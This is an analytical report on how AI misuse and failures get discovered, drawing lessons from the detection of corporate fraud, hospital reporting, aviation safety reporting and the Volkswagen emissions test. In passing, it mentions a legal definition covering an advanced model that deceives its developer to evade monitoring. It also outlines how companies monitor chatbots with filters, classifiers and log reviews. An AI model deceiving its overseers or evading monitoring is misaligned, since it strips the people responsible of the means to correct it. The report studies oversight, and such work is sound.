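# Who Discovers AI Misuse and Failures, and What That Means for Oversight

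## From an unnoticed event to public knowledge

AI incidents are events in which an AI system, or a person using one, causes or nearly causes harm. Companies, courts and governments can respond only to incidents that somebody notices, traces to a cause and reports. Staff at AI companies, victims and their families, academics, reporters and officials all do this work. They see different evidence and have different reasons to speak or keep quiet, so the choice of who gets funding, access and protection affects which incidents become known.

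AI misuse is a person's use of an AI system to do harm, for instance to defraud people, break into computers or make abuse images. AI failure is an AI system causing or nearly causing harm that its operator did not intend, as when a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts and makes a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions. It adds a third group, systemic risks such as effects on the labour market, which seldom have a single moment of discovery.

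Misuse differs from failure in the purpose of the use, regardless of the damage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, takes the idea of a system's intended purpose from the European Union's AI Act. It codes a case as misuse when someone used the system against that purpose, even if the system worked as designed. The misuser can be the organisation that deployed the system, an ordinary user, or a third party such as an attacker.

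Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The OECD's proposed definitions, in *Name it to tame it*, reserve "incident" for actual harm and call an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also counts near harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split in law. The EU's "serious incident" covers only harm that has happened, whereas California's SB 53 also covers certain cases in which an advanced model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. The broader definition is more useful for studying discovery because an engineer who catches a dangerous fault before release has discovered something, even though it harmed nobody.

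### Five steps

Suppose a fraud ring opens a few accounts with a commercial chatbot on 5 January. The ring uses the chatbot to write messages from a fictitious investment adviser and translate them into six languages. Over the spring, the ring takes money from several hundred people. Five steps lie between the first message and public knowledge of the fraud.

The ring leaves traces from the first day. The chatbot company's logs hold the prompts and replies, the messaging service has records of which accounts sent the texts, and the victims have the texts and their bank statements. Chatbot logs from real cases can be very revealing. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), an account of fraud networks that the company had banned from ChatGPT, describes a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, whose staff used the chatbot to draw up schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places. Some of them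 asked it about the criminal penalties for online scams. These logs are the most useful trace, but they may not exist. If the ring runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers, the developer has no log of the prompts, and discovery has to start with the victims. Bengio and colleagues note that the use of such models is harder to monitor.

First notice is the moment someone first sees that something is wrong, whether or not they know the cause. Suppose a retired teacher's daughter spots a third large transfer on her mother's bank statement on 20 March, and the chatbot company's software flags one of the ring's accounts on 2 May. Detection lag is the time from the start of an incident to first notice by a given channel, so it is 74 days for the family and 117 for the company. The daughter doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. The company's software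 has little evidence to detect, because most of the scammers' requests, OpenAI found, were simple tasks such as translation, and a request to translate a friendly greeting looks much the same whoever makes it. Luck can shorten the lag, as it did when a ring that sent bulk texts to American phone numbers happened to reach an OpenAI investigator.

The next step is attribution, or establishing which AI system, company or user was responsible. The daughter can take the messages to the police, but they cannot reliably tell from the wording that a chatbot wrote them, let alone which one. Bengio and colleagues report that tools for detecting AI-generated content have limited success, and people can remove the watermarks that some systems embed. OpenAI caught scammers telling ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, apparently because readers now saw them as a sign of machine writing.

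A lead from another company can help more than the text itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and its members also posed as police to demand fines. Even so, one company's logs may cover only part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work.

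An analyst who has identified the invented ring can close its accounts, but she cannot freeze its bank balance or arrest anyone. Escalation means passing a signal to someone with the power to act, and a real case shows how this step can fail. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it for violating its usage policy, but nobody told the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI found a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

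OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the failure to alert police, the broadcaster DW reported. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police. Either way, the company had noticed the first account and knew which user it belonged to, but did not pass this information to police.

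The last step is disclosure, which means telling the victims, the authorities or the public. A referral to the police is both escalation and disclosure, but a company can also ban a ring without telling anyone. The teacher then never learns who deceived her, and the ring can move to a rival chatbot whose staff have had no warning. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI passed indicators to other companies and to the authorities, and on 31 July 2026 it published an account of the network, which it had disrupted earlier in the year. It could not say how much the victims had lost, though the scammers' own conversations suggested hundreds of targets and mentioned unverified individual losses of thousands of dollars.

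Several parties could each claim part of the discovery of the invented ring. The daughter noticed the fraud, the messaging service may have supplied the link, an analyst identified the accounts, the police may have acted, and a newspaper may have told everyone else. A record that lists a single discoverer credits only one of them, so two records of the same event can list different discoverers.

### How the traces of misuse and failure differ

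The chatbot in the invented fraud worked properly, producing fluent text on request, so an engineer looking for errors would have found none. Evidence of misuse comes from the pattern of an account's activity and from what happened to the victims, and it points to a person who is trying to hide. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, draws a related distinction between security reports, which need more information about the attacker, and reports of model failures, which usually start from the harm.

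The traces of a failure are wrong outputs, test records and, in the worst cases, injuries. Nobody is hiding this evidence, yet automated monitoring misses many failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. One monitor reproduced in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. That monitor would not detect a wrong answer delivered on time, and users were often the ones who reported bad outputs. Part of the gap arose because nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service.

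Some failures are even harder to see because the harm to each person is small and spread across many people. For example, a hiring tool that marks down one group of applicants by a few points doesn't trigger an alert. Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that discovery then depends entirely on reports from affected individuals. But those individuals may not be able to recognize the problem either, because each rejected applicant sees only one rejection. Someone has to gather many such cases before there is a pattern to report.

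Misuse and failure also differ in who has a reason to conceal them. A fraudster hides his misuse from the chatbot company, which has some interest in catching him. After a failure, the company that holds the outputs and test records may also be the one held responsible for the damage, which would give it a reason to keep the failure quiet.

### Six channels

A detection channel is a kind of actor, with its own access and motives, that can bring a problem to light. Six matter most for AI. The first, company monitoring, is the software and staff an AI company uses to watch its own systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews that look for what both have missed. The second channel is affected people, who may be users, victims or bystanders. The third is outside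 researchers at universities, security firms and non-profit groups. The fourth is employees acting on their own. An analyst who flags a suspicious account is part of company monitoring, but if her managers drop the matter and she takes it to a regulator, she is a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act. The fifth is journalists. The sixth is regulators and auditors, who are mandated monitors, meaning actors whose job or legal duty is to look for the problem.

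What a channel can contribute depends on access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it, a reason to look, and the freedom to speak. The comparison below is rough, and some individual actors don't fit it.

| Channel | Access to evidence | Skill to read it | Reason to look | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring | High: logs, outputs, test records | High, though false alarms use up staff time | Mixed: abuse hurts the company, and so does news of it | Low without management's consent |
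| Affected people | Their own messages, losses and injuries | Good on the harm, poor on the AI system | High once harm strikes | High, though shame or fear can keep them quiet |
| Outside researchers | Public outputs and their own tests; rarely logs | High | High for new findings, lower for routine cases | High, within contracts and terms of service |
| Employees | High within their own area | High | Uneven: a conscience on one side, a career on the other | Low without legal protection |
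| Journalists | Low until a source provides records | Moderate; they often borrow expertise | High for a striking story | High |
| Regulators and auditors | High where the law grants it | Depends on staffing | A duty | Moderate: confidentiality rules apply |

No channel is strong in all four columns, and some of the best-documented cases come from several channels together. AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation with the television programme *Frontline*, began to establish which companies' technology the scam compounds of Myanmar run on, which neither victims nor chatbot logs could show alone. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had forced to work in one of the compounds, had access to records showing that he had targeted some 50,000 people in a month, and he smuggled them out. C4ADS, a non-profit group that studies global security, helped to establish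 that developers had built the scammers' software on American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini. The firm TRM Labs traced the takings of the software's buyers through cryptocurrency records, and the journalists were able to publish. AP found no evidence that the American technology companies had broken the law, but it quoted watchdogs who say that the companies have the technical capacity to do more to stop such abuse but lack the legal and commercial incentives, which in the table's terms means that they have access and skill but too little reason to look.

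### A channel's share of cases and the value of more effort

A funder or legislator who wants to strengthen the channel that finds the most cases will get very different answers about company monitoring depending on whose records they consult. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) analysed 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. In Microsoft's own files, automated monitors had raised more than 60% of the generative-AI incidents. The two figures cover different kinds of events, since most of Microsoft's incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments, while Mumtaz and colleagues removed malicious misuse from their sample. They also warn that the public database probably under-represents problems that companies find and fix before anyone outside hears of them.

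Better records would not settle where to spend more money, because the share of past cases each channel found is an average and doesn't show what additional spending would find. Imagine that company monitoring found 60 of 100 known cases and outside researchers found 5. Another million dollars might bring in only two more cases through monitoring, if the existing software already catches the easy ones, but ten through researchers, if the money paid for access to logs they have never seen. Under other assumptions, monitoring would find more. The value of the spending also depends on whether a second channel would have found the same case a day later, and whether the extra effort leads to discovery early enough to spare the next victim. A formal model of spending has to estimate these quantities, which a tally of who discovered past cases does not contain.

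Oversight can also improve without detecting more misuse. After the killings in Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary wrote that under OpenAI's revised protocol, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today. Software had already detected that account, and OpenAI changed the rule for referring it. The second account went undetected, so a looser referral rule would not have helped.

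## Who detects corporate fraud

Corporate fraud has a longer record than AI incidents and is hard to uncover for similar reasons. The evidence is inside a company and divided among several people, and those who understand it best may lose their jobs if they speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who first exposed the frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They wrote, in summary, that detection "takes a village" when they published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010.

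### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 frauds

When bad news pushes down a company's share price, American law firms sue on behalf of shareholders almost automatically. Any fraud that mattered to investors should therefore have led to a lawsuit, so the three economists started from a register of 2,171 such suits. They kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which have enough money to attract lawyers. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million, and a few special types, such as disputes over how banks allotted shares in new listings. From the remaining 230, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known that its optimistic forecast would prove wrong, leaving 216. The companies nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so these are, strictly speaking, alleged frauds.

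To identify the first revealer, the economists searched the press and found about 800 articles per case. A law student and at least one of the three economists coded each case separately, and a year later the economists coded everything again without looking at the earlier answers. They looked for the person or organisation whose action started the exposure, which in a number of cases was not the whistleblower the press had named. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. They checked the dates against share prices, which fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the chosen article, so investors had probably learned something new.

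Two coding rules affect the results. An article counted as a journalist's discovery unless it credited someone else, so a fraud exposed through an employee's secret tip would be credited to the journalist. Because short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to spread bad news anonymously, the economists added 17 frauds to the five originally credited to them. In those 17 cases, bets against the company had risen unusually far in the three months before the exposure. Such betting suggests that somebody suspected trouble, but it doesn't establish that the same person made it public.

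### No channel found more than a fifth

Management or the board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. The economists left these out of the comparison because internal controls also stop an unknown number of frauds before outsiders hear of them. Mumtaz and colleagues suspected the same gap in the AI Incident Database. The table covers the other 152 cases, and its last column weights each case by the resulting fines and settlements, with the largest amounts capped.

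| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
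| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

In the 2007 working paper, Dyck and colleagues gave slightly different figures, though employees still ranked first. They credited employees with detecting 19% of cases, industry regulators with 16%, journalists and auditors with 14% each, and the SEC, which polices American securities markets, with 6%.

Of the groups in the table, auditors, the SEC and industry regulators come closest to being mandated monitors, and together they exposed 46 of the 152 frauds, or 30%. But NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary of the working paper, points out that external auditors had a duty to disclose fraud if they found it but no duty to search for it, and that industry regulators were looking for other things. The head of one of the four big accounting firms described an audit as a check on the accuracy of financial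 statements, based on information the company provides. An audit of an AI company would have the same weakness if the auditors saw only what the company gave them.

### Access, money and reputation

Dyck and colleagues tested whether three characteristics of the actors explain this pattern: access to inside information through their work, the chance to earn money by exposing fraud, and the chance to advance their careers by doing so. Their conditional logit model gives each of the ten kinds of actor a score *s* based on these characteristics. The predicted probability that actor *j* exposes a given fraud is exp(*s*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all ten.

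A monetary incentive raised the probability that an actor revealed a fraud by 23 percentage points and a career incentive raised it by 11.5 points, while a lack of inside access lowered it by 15 points. The access effect was no longer statistically significant when the economists weighted cases by size, perhaps because outsiders are willing to investigate a large enough fraud. These estimates are less solid than they look. The group with a monetary incentive consisted of short sellers and healthcare employees, so the 23-point estimate depends heavily on the 17 cases that the economists had reassigned to short sellers. They also decided which actors had inside access based on where the revealers in these same cases got their information.

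Healthcare offers a simpler test of whether rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The difference remained after the economists accounted for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had.

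The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only 17 healthcare cases, and money cannot explain all seven exposures. Weston Smith, a vice president of the hospital company HealthSouth, filed no lawsuit and seems to have come forward to limit his own legal liability. He was sentenced to 27 months in prison and had to pay $6.9 million.

Most employees who exposed fraud could expect to suffer for it. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved to five towns in the next ten years, although he eventually collected $70 million. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, could not hope for such a reward. He tried to bet against the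 company's shares but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short seller, a newspaper, the government and a plaintiffs' lawyer, and got one small consulting contract. Employees who spoke presumably thought it was worth the consequences, so those who stayed silent may well have expected worse.

Journalists had more to gain. The economists compared 17 reporters who had exposed frauds with 154 colleagues in similar posts at the same outlets. After a year, 18% of the 17 had been promoted and none demoted, compared with 10% and 12% of their colleagues. After three years, promotion rates were nearly equal, but 6% of the reporters who exposed frauds had been demoted, compared with 26% of the others. Reporters build reputations on stories that people read, which would explain why journalists' share of the frauds exposed rises from 13%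 to 24% when larger frauds are given more weight. Of the eleven frauds that daily newspapers exposed, ten appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* or *The New York Times*. Smaller companies and technical violations are unlikely to get much of this attention.

Auditors had the access that journalists lacked, but exposing fraud hurt their business. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the time it was revealed, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out another way. The economists found no significant gain in new clients to make up for these losses.

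### What changed after Enron

In July 2002, Congress responded to accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom by passing the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The Act moved the hiring and firing of auditors from management to independent directors, restricted the consulting that audit firms could do, and gave the SEC a bigger budget. Auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after their incentives changed, rising from 7 of the 114 that ended before the Act (6%) to 9 of the 38 that ended after it (24%). The share exposed by all mandated monitors, which include the SEC and industry regulators as well as auditors, rose from 23% to 53%. Fear of liability after Enron may have mattered as much as the new rules, but the economists could not separate the causes because everything changed within a few months.

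The Act also protected employees who reported fraud from dismissal, and required companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting. Yet the employees' share of cases fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job helps little if coworkers shun the whistleblower and promotions stop, and that job protection is worthless if the company goes bankrupt. But the later period contained only five employee cases, and when the economists weighted cases by size, the employees' share rose from 15% to 24%. The figures therefore don't clearly show that legal protection increased reporting, and there are too few cases to prove that it failed.

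### Fraud against the employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has published its own count since 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External auditors found only about 2%, although 83% of the victim organisations had their accounts audited. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) reported similar results, with tips also at 43% and employees supplying 52% of them.

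ACFE counted methods of detection, such as tips, whereas Dyck and colleagues counted who detected the fraud. Tips uncovered 43% of ACFE's cases and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 24% of cases, which is not very far from the 17% that Dyck and colleagues found. The studies differ more in how much fraud the organisations discovered themselves, and much of that difference comes from who committed the fraud and who its victims were.

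ACFE studies people who defraud the organisation they work for. Nine in ten of its cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and the median loss was $104,000. The economists studied companies that had misled their investors, where the median fines and settlements came to $34 million. If a clerk invents invoices, the employer is the victim, so a colleague can report it to a boss who wants to know. But if senior managers falsify the accounts, an internal report may go straight to the people responsible. Consistent with this, frauds by owners and executives in ACFE's data had run for a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

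The two studies also draw on different kinds of record. Every fraud in the economists' sample had reached the courts and the press. ACFE asked certified examiners, most of whom worked in-house for a single organisation, to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 1% of these cases reached the media as part of the organisation's response. The organisations did not report 46% of the cases to law enforcement, and 35% of those that didn't report gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. ACFE's survey therefore includes cases that would never enter a public database. It misses frauds that nobody investigated, and it excludes any case in which the examiner was not reasonably sure who committed the fraud.

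AI misuse often resembles fraud against an employer, because scammers who use a company's chatbot are abusing the company's service. An AI failure for which the company may have to pay is closer to the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. ACFE's high figures for internal detection are therefore a better guide to misuse than to failures.

### How much fraud goes undetected

Both counts cover only detected fraud, and insiders' estimates of how much remains undetected depend on their position. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies 2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025), consultants, external auditors and officials estimated that a typical public company loses 4% of its revenue to fraud, while directors and audit committee members estimated 2%.

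Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a way to measure undetected fraud. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest American audit firms and had Enron among its clients. When the scandal destroyed Andersen, companies that had done nothing to attract attention had to find new auditors and came under suspicion because Andersen had audited them. Regulators, investors and journalists also looked at them more closely. Dyck reports in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that three times as much fraud was detected at these companies as at companies that had used other auditors.

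To see what follows from that ratio, suppose there were 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies, with 90 in each group committing fraud. The extra scrutiny exposes all 90 among the former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 30 among the others. An observer sees only the 90 and the 30. If the two groups were equally honest to begin with, ordinary scrutiny must catch 30 frauds in every 90, or one third. In general:

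detection rate = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. The economists checked this for 1998 to 2000 with eight measures of misconduct, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on any of them. The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is surely too optimistic. Any missed frauds would lower the estimated detection rate, so one third is an upper limit, apart from sampling error. For example, if the 90 exposed frauds were only part of 120, and the other companies also had 120, ordinary scrutiny caught 30 out of 120, or one quarter.

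The scrutiny of former Andersen clients probably exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, these companies should have had fewer frauds left to expose later, but from 2004 to 2006 their rate of exposed fraud was similar to that of other companies.

The comparison used 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. It included only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Estimated detection rates ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors uncovered to 52% for misconduct that led to SEC enforcement. The economists' preferred estimate, 33%, has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the rate at one quarter.

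They used the detection rate to estimate how many companies were cheating. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, and dividing that by the 33% detection rate gives about 10%. But the 33% comes from accounting misconduct, while the 3.4% includes other offences that a new auditor would struggle to spot, such as hiding a price-fixing deal from investors. The estimated detection rate for that wider class was 47%, which gives about 7%. The 2014 draft estimated one company in seven. The exact number is uncertain, but in every version about half or more of all fraud stayed hidden.

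The shares for employees, journalists and auditors cover only the frauds that were discovered. The shares may be quite different for hidden frauds, which could include many that employees knew about but were afraid to report. The Andersen episode is also useful for deciding where to spend money, because it is a rare case in which scrutiny increased suddenly and the result was measured. The same kinds of actor who had missed most frauds found about three times as many once they had a strong reason to look, although nobody measured what the extra scrutiny cost.

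### Hotlines and rewards

If employees know about many frauds, a company can try to make reporting easier. ACFE reports a median loss of $100,000 at organisations with a hotline and $150,000 at those without, and a median time to detection of 12 months with a hotline and 17 without. However, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. The difference in median loss was the same between organisations with and without external audits, even though the auditors themselves caught almost none of the frauds. Perhaps audits deter fraud, or perhaps organisations that pay for audits are better run in other ways, which may also be true of organisations with hotlines.

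The evidence for training staff to recognise fraud is weaker still. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* cites ACFE's finding that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received such training as a sign that training makes hotlines more effective. But 67% of all the victim organisations trained their employees, so the figure would probably be close to 71% even if training made no difference.

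The healthcare comparison provides better evidence for rewards, and Dyck and colleagues proposed extending them to corporate fraud in general. The usual objection is that the prospect of a large payment will encourage false accusations. The economists measured the share of shareholder suits that failed their filters, for example because a judge dismissed the suit or it settled for a small sum. In healthcare, 13 of 30 suits (43%) failed, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries. The manuscript prints 36.7% for healthcare, which doesn't match its own counts. So rewards had not flooded healthcare with weak shareholder suits. But investors filed these suits, and the objection concerns reports by employees. A baseless complaint that government lawyers read and rejected would seldom have moved the share price, so it would usually be missing from the sample. How much official time such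 complaints waste remains an open question.

Critics also worry that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels. An employee who would receive a share of what the government recovers has little financial reason to tell a supervisor who could quietly fix the problem, and may gain by waiting while the sum grows. Neither the economists nor ACFE tested this. Of ACFE's whistleblowers who went to a person rather than a formal channel, 32% went first to their direct supervisor, the most common choice. But only 14% of the victim organisations offered rewards, so the figure is weak evidence of how people behave when a large payment is available outside. Where organisations did offer rewards, frauds came to light after 8 months instead of 12, but the median loss was only 7% lower, the smallest difference for any of the 18 controls ACFE examined. The economists add that rewards might make colleagues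 distrust one another, though they knew of no sign of this in industries where employees could claim them.

The harm from bypassing internal reporting depends on who is committing the fraud. A supervisor can stop a thieving clerk the same afternoon, while the reward suits that settled in the economists' sample took five to ten years. But if the finance director is falsifying the accounts, an internal report gives him time to destroy the evidence, so reporting outside the company is safer. A reward scheme could therefore pay people who report internally first, with an exception for cases that implicate senior management.

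The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers out of money that the government recovers, which in the settled cases meant rewards of $35 million or more. This would be hard to copy for AI, because when an engineer reports a dangerous fault before anyone suffers harm, there is no recovered money to share with her. Rewards for that kind of report would need a separate fund. A law that only protected AI employees from retaliation would give them roughly what Sarbanes–Oxley gave corporate whistleblowers.

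## Who detects safety failures and security breaches in other industries

People who commit fraud try to hide it, which helps explain why so much corporate fraud goes undetected. Hospitals' own reporting systems also miss much of the harm to patients, even though that harm is mostly unintended, happens around trained staff and usually leaves traces in the medical record.

### Hospitals: staff reports against patient records

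American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, must track the harm their care causes. They rely heavily on incident reports, in which a nurse or doctor describes what went wrong. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), compared such reports with patients' records.

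HHS OIG randomly sampled 780 of the nearly one million Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders checked records and billing data for warning signs, such as a return to hospital within 30 days, and physicians then reviewed 420 cases. The physicians found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, not all of which involved a mistake. The harm ranged from temporary problems that needed treatment to death.

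HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them (14%). Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. The true reporting rate may be somewhat higher than 14%, because HHS OIG asked two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of liability.

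David Classen and colleagues found an even wider gap in 2011, when they compared detection methods on 795 patient records from three hospitals. Staff had reported 4 harmful events, while reviewers who examined the records found 354. The reviewers used the Global Trigger Tool, a list of clues, such as an order for an antidote, that nurses use to decide which records to read closely. HHS OIG's nurses used a modified version of it.

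All 189 hospitals that answered HHS OIG had a reporting system. According to hospital administrators, staff had not thought of 62% of the events as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall is sudden and looks like an accident, whereas an infection develops over days. Another 25% of events were of a kind that staff usually report. Even if staff had reported all of these, the reporting rate would have risen only to 38%. These explanations came from administrators rather than from the staff who had not reported, so fear of blame may matter more than the explanations suggest.

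HHS OIG later repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals had missed 49% of harm events. HHS OIG compared this with the earlier figure of 86%, but the improvement is hard to judge because the later study also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reported that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16% of events. If they had not, they missed 65%. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

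Even when hospitals captured an event, they often didn't change a policy or report it to the authorities. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after 5. In the second, hospitals had captured 94 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to the authorities, but they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

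Incident reports are incomplete, which makes them a poor way to count harm. Administrators knew this but still valued them for understanding how harm happened, because a nurse who was in the room can describe the circumstances and the breakdown in procedure, which someone reading the chart later may be unable to reconstruct.

### Aviation: reports in exchange for limited immunity

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to a historical account by NASA (2021). The United crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

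The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports from pilots since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how they are handled. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, descends below her assigned altitude, and reports it to NASA. Two analysts read her report within five working days, and one of them may phone her for details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with her name and the date, removes any other identifying details, and destroys the original.

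The strip is her proof that she reported in time. If the FAA pursues the matter, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days of committing it or learning about it, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. The policy does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

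Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers all file reports with NASA, which received 106,087 in 2023, or 408 per working day. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver of punishment. The reports are no less useful for this, but the waiver probably affects their content, because it gives pilots a strong reason to report their own mistakes and no extra reason to report other people's.

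By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned two FAA charts that showed the same holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting, running in different directions. The FAA agreed that the charts conflicted and scheduled a correction. NASA could not have ordered the correction, because ASRS has no authority to fix problems and depends on the cooperation of those who do.

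The reports also can't establish how common a hazard is. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. An increase could likewise come from more danger, more flying or more willingness to report. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the database as a valid statistical sample, as people have commonly done.

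The confidentiality that encourages pilots to report also makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, an investigator cannot ask the reporter new questions. Confidentiality makes sense for honest mistakes, where the main aim is to prevent the next one, but it would make much less sense for AI misuse, because stopping a fraudster requires identifying them.

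### Cars: a defect hidden from the official test

Nurses and pilots are often present when something goes wrong, but the owner of a diesel car cannot tell how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, it emits. American regulators approved new models based on a laboratory test in which the car followed a set driving routine on rollers, and Volkswagen's diesels passed it for years.

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the work, hoping to show European regulators that diesels could be clean. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the legal limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens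 had met the limit in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator.

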